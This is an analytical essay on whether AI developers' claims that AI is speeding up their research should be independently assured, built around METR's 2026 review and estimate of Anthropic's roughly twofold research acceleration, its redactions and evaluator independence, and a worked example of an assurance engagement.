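AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement, appears to rule this arrangement out. It asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, and that no payment depend on their findings. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can expect to keep after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some other signatories run or work for organizations that would do the evaluating. The letter doesn't insist that someone other than the developer pay or choose the evaluator, so meeting all its conditions would still leave out half of what Gujarat changed.

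METR has fewer conflicts of interest than Accenture. It is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. METR had six people in Anthropic's offices using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

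Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet, because any organization that studies Anthropic from the inside needs Anthropic's permission. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR wouldn't lose a fee, but it would lose the access that makes its work valuable. This gives Anthropic leverage over METR, even if Anthropic never intends to use it.

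Sharing an office also creates a familiarity threat. Bank supervision has this problem because regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks, and staff told him that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Rotating the people stationed at the company would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

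Finally, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. The open letter would also allow such redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. This power is considerable, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment of research speed.

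A redaction hides evidence from the reader but, unlike a scope limitation, not from the evaluator. METR saw the redacted evidence and could use it, so it didn't need to qualify its conclusion because of the redactions. Readers of a company's accounts can't see all the evidence behind the audit opinion either, because auditors don't publish their working papers. But in many countries a regulator can inspect those papers and penalize the auditor if the papers don't support the auditor's opinion. No comparable body inspects the work of AI evaluators, although Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one.

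## METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published two reports on 5 November. One reviews what Anthropic had written, and the other gives METR's own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

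### The factor of 2

The number comes from a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that this speedup is plausibly caused by AI automating the research, rather than by faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

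METR calls this an early warning threshold. It is meant to give warning before the danger arrives, so Anthropic can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. A reader of the August report would have understood "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, which it shared with METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

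METR has a point. Suppose the interest on the tile factory's loan goes up if the site uses at least 42,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the factory's meters are accurate only to within 5,000. An owner with a reading of 41,300 could truthfully tell the bank that the best estimate was below 42,000. But the bank would also want to know how close the reading was to 42,000, and that the meters were not accurate enough to show whether the site had actually stayed below it.

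Under the assurance standards, an omission can count as a misstatement, so a provider would probably have asked Anthropic to publish its doubts along with its estimate. Anthropic did publish some of them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic expressed lower confidence in the public version because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. That disclosure is useful, but it is weaker than an admission that the company might already be past the threshold.

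In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. A company that measures 1.97 and thinks its research is still accelerating should presumably expect to reach 2 soon, so it matters less whether it had reached 2 in July. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

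### What METR saw

In May 2026, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

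METR gathered much more evidence the second time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 28 person-weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

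*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list from METR, which called the access unprecedented. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic for their scores. An assurance provider would normally want to rerun at least a few of those tests. It would also want evidence that the list of models was complete, since leaving out a disappointing one could make progress look faster.

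METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. METR used most of them for data analysis, so it seems to have analyzed Anthropic's data with Anthropic's product, an unusual but probably harmless form of dependence.

### How METR estimated the pace

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

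acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main result is an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scores that rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since would give that figure. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would previously have made in two years.

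The earlier period falls almost entirely within the industry's faster growth, which Epoch AI dates from April 2024, so METR found a second acceleration. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic itself had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This is a sensible choice for measuring research speed because a model can help build its successor for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

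The unreleased models also helped METR distinguish a lasting increase in the rate of progress from a single jump. If scores rise by 19 points in a year, they may have risen steadily at a new, faster rate, or one unusually good model may have added 9 points to the 10 expected at the old rate. In the second case, scores will rise by only 10 points the next year. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. The newer internal models made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic gave when it released a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9.

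The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the scale. The assumptions about the scale matter a great deal.

A capability index ranks tasks by difficulty, but the distances between ranks have to be assumed because capability has no natural unit like the megawatt-hour. Suppose the ranks are rungs on a ladder, and the best model climbs from rung 10 to rung 12 in one year and from rung 12 to rung 15 in the next. If the rungs are evenly spaced, progress was 1.5 times as fast in the second year. If the rungs above 12 are only half as far apart, it was 0.75 times as fast. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed difficulty was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

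METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading and 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic.

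| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Most of the team, but not all, judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. This overall judgment is not an average of the other rows, and it rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

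The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks mostly consist of problems with gradable answers. Lorica points out that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. News coverage tended to omit this qualification. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a good deal broader than what METR measured.

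### How much of the acceleration came from AI

An increase from 10 points a year to 19 could have many causes. Anthropic hired many people, bought a lot of computing power and may have had some good ideas. METR had to judge how much of the increase would have happened without AI, which is the same problem that forecasters of deforestation failed to solve.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. But by October 2026, it judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

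The 80% figure is a subjective estimate that METR described as substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

The interviews show why the research acceleration was so hard to judge. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but nobody knows how many of the extra experiments were worth running. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Staff also described early signs that AI was doing some parts of model training more autonomously.

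In informal Slack polls in October, staff put their average speedup from the most capable internal model at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Its own trials with programmers had shown how far people can misjudge their speedup, and emoji votes cast in front of colleagues are not clearly more reliable than the estimates in those trials.

Cotra argues that the 12 is nonetheless consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In this simple model, a laboratory's progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and growth in compute stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling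 the rate requires labour to become nine times as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find.

The model reasonably explains how both numbers could be true, but it doesn't confirm either. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power in finding new algorithms, the same tripling would need only about a fivefold gain. The assumptions can vary so much that a poll result of 5 would have seemed to fit about as well as 12.

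METR's estimate of AI's share also affects what "a factor of 2" means. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and now runs at 20. If AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI adds 8 points and progress without it would run at 12. AI has therefore made progress 20/12, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The true figure may be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period.)

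On these numbers, progress is twice as fast as it was in the past, but less than twice as fast as it would be now without AI. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August statement as a claim that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The first condition of the threshold, however, compares progress with the past. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled its research speed and still have crossed the threshold, if "plausibly attributable" to AI allows a fifth of the increase to come from something else.

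### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them.

METR used that right at the top of its assessment, stating that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

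According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration. It also includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year, but readers cannot see what it considered.

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A reader with the full report would probably better understand why METR settled on 2, but would not necessarily be much more confident in the number.

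Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied to the assessment on X. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

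This argument for secrecy is better than most companies have, because anyone who worries about the pace of AI development should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for increasing it. But the argument gets stronger the more AI speeds up research, so the evidence is likely to be least available when readers most need it. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

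Brinsa objects less to the speedup itself than to how little outsiders can see of it and how late they see it. Readers of the August report waited about twelve weeks to learn that Anthropic had privately thought it might be over the threshold. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if the report could not be released otherwise, and suggests that Congress should demand the full version. Letting a few more people read the evidence would help, even if they could not publish it either. The public currently has only one team's interpretation of evidence that the team itself found ambiguous.

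### A review and a direct evaluation

The two reports correspond to different kinds of engagement.

| | Review of the risk report | METR's own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | Anthropic | METR |
| Nearest equivalent | Attestation engagement | Direct engagement |
| Criteria | Anthropic's threshold | An index, dates and method that METR selected |
| Conclusion | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast |

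An assurance provider may test a company's estimate against one of its own, and METR did something similar when it compared its evidence with Anthropic's statement. But nobody has checked METR's estimate the way METR checked Anthropic's. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, regards evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as important alongside access. METR has the expertise, but an outsider could not repeat its full assessment.

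Criteria are the weakest part of both reports. The criterion for METR's review was Anthropic's threshold, which leaves a provider to decide what counts as a "sustained" rate and when AI began "contributing much" to research. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after Anthropic released Claude Code, so it may not be the one the policy intends. Another evaluator could reasonably end the baseline earlier and get a different multiple.

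METR based its assessment on an index that the company maintains, and measured it in ways that give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Criteria that loose would fail the reliability test. METR deserves credit for publishing the range, because reporting only 1.9 and its confidence interval would have left readers to assume that the method was settled.

METR's independence looks better. It took no fee and did not need Anthropic's money, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. It also had more control over the text than in some of its other work. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its September summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, although METR signed off on the final version. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove information but not change the conclusions.

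Familiarity is more of a concern, because METR has published at least seven other evaluations or reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring and risk reports since October 2025, and it depends on the company's goodwill to continue this work. However, an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had trouble knowing which answer to give. A factory that commissions a pollution audit always wants a lower number, but Anthropic could benefit from either a high figure, which helps it sell shares on the promise of AI that builds AI, or a low one, which keeps it under its own threshold.

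METR has its own interest in the result, because part of its new funding is for tracking recursive self-improvement, and donors may find that work more urgent if Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

METR saw the redacted evidence itself, so the redactions were not a scope limitation. METR's reliance on Anthropic for the unreleased models' scores is closer to one, but METR chose not to ask for access to those models. The most important missing evidence is a record of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. No such record existed, so an assurance provider would treat this as uncertainty in an estimate and ask whether the company had adequately disclosed that uncertainty.

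METR's conclusions resemble neither limited nor reasonable assurance. In a limited assurance conclusion, the provider states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material error, but METR had found plenty that did. A provider that suspected a material error would also have had to determine whether it was likely, but METR stopped at "plausible". More weeks at Anthropic might not have led to a firmer conclusion, because the available evidence is compatible with a figure above or below 2.

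METR's assessment falls short of reasonable assurance, which requires a low risk of being wrong, because METR would not have been surprised to learn that the true figure was 1.3. Its agreement that catastrophic risk was low is worded more like a positive opinion, but it is a judgment about danger rather than confirmation of a measurement. The assessment also doesn't fit the AI Assurance Levels well, because METR had access to computing records and staff from across the company, as a level 2 auditor would, but lacked the access to models that even level 1 includes.

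METR came closest to reasonable assurance when it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It could be confident on this point because machines log the compute used to train each model, much as meters record electricity use. An assurance provider could test those logs and give a positive opinion on how fast compute grew.

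## Does the precedent carry over?

The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. An AI developer knows more than its readers about how fast its research is going, and it gains from what they believe.
2. When companies report on themselves like this, outside assurance makes their figures more reliable.
3. The conditions that let assurance work exist for acceleration claims, or could be built.
4. So developers should have their acceleration claims assured.

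The last step doesn't strictly follow from the other three, because something else might do the same job better or more cheaply.

### Whether developers' figures need checking

Developers' figures may already be honest. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, on models from eight developers and compared its scores with the reported ones.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
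|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems rare.

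This is good evidence that developers don't invent their scores, but weaker evidence that they don't exaggerate them slightly. Epoch AI's standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but eight coin tosses produce at least six heads about 14% of the time. The comparison also covers only one model per developer and one benchmark.

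Anyone with access to a model can rerun GPQA Diamond, so a developer that inflated its score would expect somebody to notice. Outsiders can't check a speedup claim this way, because they would have to repeat a year of the developer's research without AI. The matching scores may therefore show only that developers report accurately when outsiders can check, which would be a reason to let outsiders check more of their figures.

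Outsiders have also found it harder to confirm acceleration than to confirm test scores. The think tank IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Both results could be right, since Anthropic can score models that outsiders can't use. But a reader had no way to tell which one to believe, which is the problem the first premise describes.

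### Incentives in both directions

A company raising money benefits from reporting a high figure. Tom's Hardware noted that all the figures in Anthropic's June essay were self-reported and unaudited, and that they came days after the company filed to go public.

A company near a safety threshold benefits from reporting a low speedup. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, which put the company below its own threshold, although it privately thought it might have crossed that threshold.

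Anthropic faces both incentives at once, but they may not cancel out, because it can give different audiences different numbers. It can tell investors how much more code its engineers produce and tell readers worried about safety that its research is less than twice as fast. Both statements can be accurate because they refer to different measures. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this, but an assurance provider would still have to look for errors in both directions.

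### Testing for overstatement and understatement

Auditors test for overstatement and understatement in opposite ways. The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed American companies, says in its rule on evidence, *AS 1105*, that a test's relevance depends partly on which of the two errors it is designed to catch.

To catch overstatement, the auditor starts with the company's records and looks for the evidence behind them. Suppose the tile factory's owner receives a grant for every megawatt-hour of solar electricity. The auditor picks some of the days in the owner's records and tries to trace each one to a meter reading. If the owner made up a day's generation, there will be no reading for it.

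To catch understatement, the auditor starts with evidence from outside the records and checks that the records include it. If the owner wants a low total to get a cheaper loan, the provider can ask the utility for a list of every meter at the address and check that the total includes each one. Testing more of the owner's entries wouldn't reveal a missing meter. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, points out that auditors built most of their standard procedures around testing in the other direction, from the records to the evidence. They may therefore be better at catching exaggeration than omissions.

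The same two methods would work on a developer's list of projects that AI had sped up. A provider would check for exaggeration by choosing projects from the list and looking for the agents' logs, the code and the dates. It would check for omissions by using the computing records to find the projects that used the most AI, then confirming that they were on the list.

A speedup needs more testing than a total because it is a ratio of recent progress to earlier progress. It comes out too high if the developer overstates recent progress or understates earlier progress, and too low if the developer does the reverse. If the assurance provider can't rule out an incentive to report too high or too low a speedup, it has to test each period for both overstatement and understatement. That takes four tests, while the factory's electricity bill might need only one.

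### Whether assurance would improve the figures

The second premise has decent support where the figure is a measurement. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly under the new system, and Berg and colleagues found that companies reported higher emissions once they had assurance. Volkswagen, the obvious counterexample, is an argument for choosing the right figures to check, because PwC's clean conclusions about its factories offered no protection against cheating on its cars. A speedup claim at least concerns what readers care about.

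The premise is much weaker where the figure depends on a counterfactual. Verifiers approved inflated baselines for forest carbon credits, and checking the paperwork of Michigan's home insulation program would probably not have revealed that its predictions were too high. An independent body could set the baseline for AI developers, as Verra now does for forest projects. That would stop a company from choosing a flattering baseline, but the body would still be guessing how fast the research would have gone without AI.

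Assurance could make things worse, because a clean report on the measured part of a claim may persuade readers to trust the causal part too. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) gives a related warning that an engagement's scope may be inappropriate if it covers the information that users will see as positive and leaves out the negative. ISSA 5000 also has providers consider whether a company has selected only the information that is easy to assure.

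### Whether the conditions exist

Assurance needs agreed criteria, people able to apply them, and a figure that is still useful when the report comes out. All three are hard to secure for acceleration claims.

Even specialists disagree about the criteria. Kwa (2026) tried to infer from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code how much more its researchers were getting done. If each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, several standard economic models all give a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

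A precise definition doesn't solve the problem by itself. Redwood Research takes the claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its current AI assistance and having no AI assistance but getting four hours' work from every technical employee in each hour, including meetings and thinking. This definition is clear enough to write into a set of criteria, but nobody can run the comparison.

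Unsettled criteria are normal for a new subject, however. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol appeared in 2001, long after companies began emitting carbon dioxide, and the oil industry took five years after Texas City to publish a standard for counting process safety events. Until a standard exists, a developer can write its own criteria if they are suitable and readers can see them. This argument works well for benchmark scores, where people disagree about which reasonable rule to adopt, but poorly for AI's effect on research speed, where it is hard to find any rule that two assurance providers could apply to the evidence and get similar answers.

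Skilled people are also scarce. ISSA 5000 distinguishes skill in assurance from expertise in the subject, and a team needs both. AI developers want to hire the people who best understand how to train models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That was a sensible safeguard, but such conflicts will keep coming up while so few people are qualified.

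A provider can bring in outside experts to cover what its own staff don't know. For example, an accountancy firm could test the records while AI evaluators reran the benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for much the same reason. The shortage is probably the easiest of the three problems to solve, because money and time would fix most of it.

Timing may be a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Large American companies publish their assured sustainability information about four months after the audit reports on their accounts. If models are improving at twice the old rate, a four-month delay means missing as much progress as eight months used to bring. Even evaluators who work much faster than accountants have this problem. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude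 Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, and by then it was directing readers to its newer assessment for a broader picture.

But the tile factory's electricity total for 2025 will still be right in 2030, and so will a properly measured speedup for a particular year, although the same rate may no longer apply by then. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. More frequent checks would help too, at least for data that machines record automatically.

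### A worked engagement

Suppose an AI developer announces, "Our models improved at twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI," and asks for assurance on the whole sentence.

The provider can't start from that wording, so the developer has to write criteria. For any given date, the developer takes the best score on a published index among the models its staff could use, and it defines improvement as the rise in that score. The recent period is the year to 30 September 2026, and the earlier period is the two years before that. "Mostly" means more than half of the increase in the rate of improvement.

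The best scores were 100 in September 2023, 120 in September 2025 and 140 in September 2026. The claimed speedup is therefore:

(140 − 120) / ((120 − 100) / 2) = 20 / 10 = 2

The provider decides that an error of more than 0.2 in this figure could change a reader's decision. It would work under ISAE 3000 but could borrow some of ISSA 5000's more detailed rules. It splits the claim into four assertions.

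| Assertion | Main evidence | Tests for limited assurance | Tests for reasonable assurance | Highest level attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: each model achieved its reported score | Saved test results, the tests, the models | Ask how staff ran the tests; match reported scores to saved results | Rerun a selection of tests, including those behind the three scores in the formula | Reasonable, if the old models or good records survive |
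| Completeness: no eligible model is missing | Computing logs, cloud suppliers' bills, records of staff access | Ask research managers; compare the list with announcements | Trace every large training run to the list | Reasonable, if the provider can see every machine's log |
| Calculation: the speedup follows the criteria | Criteria, scores, dates | Recalculate the figure | Recalculate from the original results; try the main alternative methods | Reasonable |
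| Attribution: AI caused more than half of the increase | Interviews, usage logs, headcount, computing power, any trials | Consider whether the method of estimation is appropriate | Test the assumptions or make a separate estimate | None, for the claim as written |

#### Scores

The score of 120 needs the most attention because it is used to calculate both rates. If the true score was 121, the earlier rate was 10.5 points a year and the recent rate was 19, so the speedup was 1.8. A one-point error in this score would use up nearly all of the provider's allowance.

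The provider would need more access to the models than METR has sometimes had. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. For reasonable assurance, the provider would rerun some of the developer's tests. If a tenth of the 212 scores were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one wrong score.

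If the developer has deleted a model from 2023, the provider can't rerun anything on it. Detailed results saved at the time might be enough. Otherwise, the provider has a scope limitation that affects the baseline.

Leaving the earlier period unassured would be less serious for an emissions report. Under ISSA 5000, the provider's conclusion need not cover last year's emissions. If nobody has assured them, the provider adds a paragraph saying so, and this year's total is still meaningful without them. But a speedup has no meaning without the earlier period, so the engagement has to cover the baseline.

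#### Completeness

Suppose the provider goes through the computing logs and finds a large training run that doesn't match anything on the developer's list. Staff had been using the resulting model since September 2025, and it scored 125. The developer left it out because it never released the model. With that model included, the earlier rate was 12.5 points a year and the recent rate was 15, so the speedup was only 1.2.

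A developer that wanted a low figure could leave out its newest model instead. If the next best model scored 134, the speedup would appear to be 1.4. Leaving out a model can therefore raise or lower the speedup, whereas leaving out an electricity bill can only lower the factory's total.

No developer trains a huge number of leading models, so the provider can check all of them. AS 1105 gives a small number of large items as an example of when an auditor might test everything instead of taking a sample. The developer could still hide a model on computers the provider doesn't know about. Bills from cloud suppliers help detect this because they come from outside the company, but a developer with its own data centres may not have many.

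#### Calculation

Checking the arithmetic takes a few minutes. It is harder to tell whether the developer chose its method after seeing the results. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a developer with the same freedom could largely choose its headline figure. The criteria should therefore fix the method in advance and require the developer to publish the results from the main alternative methods.

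With those rules, an assurer could reach reasonable assurance, but only about progress as the index measures it. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The developer should therefore replace "our models improved" with something more accurate, like "our models' scores on these tests improved".

#### Attribution

The rate rose from 10 points a year to 20, so "mostly because of AI" means AI caused more than 5 of the extra 10 points. Suppose the developer also hired more researchers and bought more computing power, and reasonable estimates are that these together added 2 to 7 points. If nothing else mattered, AI added 3 to 8 points, so the claim could easily be true or false.

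More interviews would probably not help. Under both ISSA 5000 and AS 1105, interviews alone are normally not enough for the higher level of assurance, and ISSA 5000 adds that more evidence of the same type may not be more persuasive. Limited assurance wouldn't help either, because a provider that has seen estimates both above and below one half could hardly report that nothing has come to its attention to suggest the claim is materially misstated.

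The provider could confirm a narrower claim, that the developer's estimate of AI's contribution follows from its stated assumptions. This would be by analogy with ISSA 5000's rule for projections based on hypothetical assumptions, under which the provider considers whether the assumptions are consistent with the purpose of the information. Such a check would be useful to a reader who wanted to vary the assumptions, but it wouldn't show that AI had caused most of the speedup.

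A randomized trial on the developer's own staff would be better evidence, and might support limited assurance on how much AI sped up the tasks in the trial. Someone would still have to estimate how much that speedup improves the resulting models. The trial would also have to avoid a problem METR had, in which programmers held back the tasks where AI helped them most.

### What the provider could sign

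The simplest solution is to leave attribution out of the claim. The developer would have to agree to this at the start, because under ISSA 5000 a company's wish to avoid an unfavorable conclusion does not justify removing information from the scope partway through.

The developer should also stop printing "mostly because of AI" next to the assured figure, since readers could easily assume the provider had checked both. It could put its estimate of AI's contribution in a separate paragraph, with its reasoning and a note that nobody had assured the estimate.

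If attribution stays in the engagement, the provider could write one conclusion on the whole claim "except for" AI's role. This would be clumsy, because the exception covers half the sentence. ISSA 5000 allows separate conclusions on different parts of the information, and a report along those lines might read:

> In our opinion, the company has properly stated, in all material respects, that its best score on the index rose at twice the earlier rate in the year to 30 September 2026. We judged this against the criteria in the appendix, which also gives the results of other methods. We express no conclusion on whether this was mostly because of AI. Nobody can observe how fast the models would have improved without AI, and the evidence we obtained is consistent with AI having caused either more or less than half of the increase. We give no assurance about the rate of improvement after 30 September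 2026.

The first paragraph assumes that the provider found no material errors, or that the developer corrected them. If the developer refused to add the missing model, the provider would have to write that the claimed speedup of 2 was wrong.

The developer might be disappointed with this report, since investors and safety researchers both want to know about the subject of the second paragraph. But even the first paragraph would improve on current practice, where readers can't tell whether a developer left a model off its list.

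### Whether something else would do better

One alternative is to let developers publish what they like and hold them liable if it is wrong. This is cheap, and the threat of a lawsuit strongly discourages lying in a registration statement. Liability also covers everything in the document, whereas an assurance provider checks only the figures it is hired to check.

However, liability works slowly and mainly protects investors, while a company that understates its speed to stay below a safety threshold may harm people who never owned its shares. Somebody also has to discover the error, which is difficult when the developer holds all the records. The threat of liability is weakest for claims about how much of a speedup AI caused. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company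 can be liable if it leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. A company that wrote "we believe this was mostly because of AI" would probably be safe if it really believed this and explained why.

IFP wants Congress to legislate for whistleblower protection and more transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated research. These measures would help with figures that are too low as well as too high. But Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency isn't enough on its own, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that companies might share some measures of automation only with select groups, such as outside auditors or government officials. Assurance has a clear advantage here, since the provider can see evidence that the developer can't publish.

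The other alternative, direct evaluation, can address questions that assurance has to leave open. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to estimate that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration and explain how unsure it was, while an assurance provider in the same position would have had to decline to give a conclusion. An expert's rough estimate is usually more useful than no conclusion to a reader who has to make a decision.

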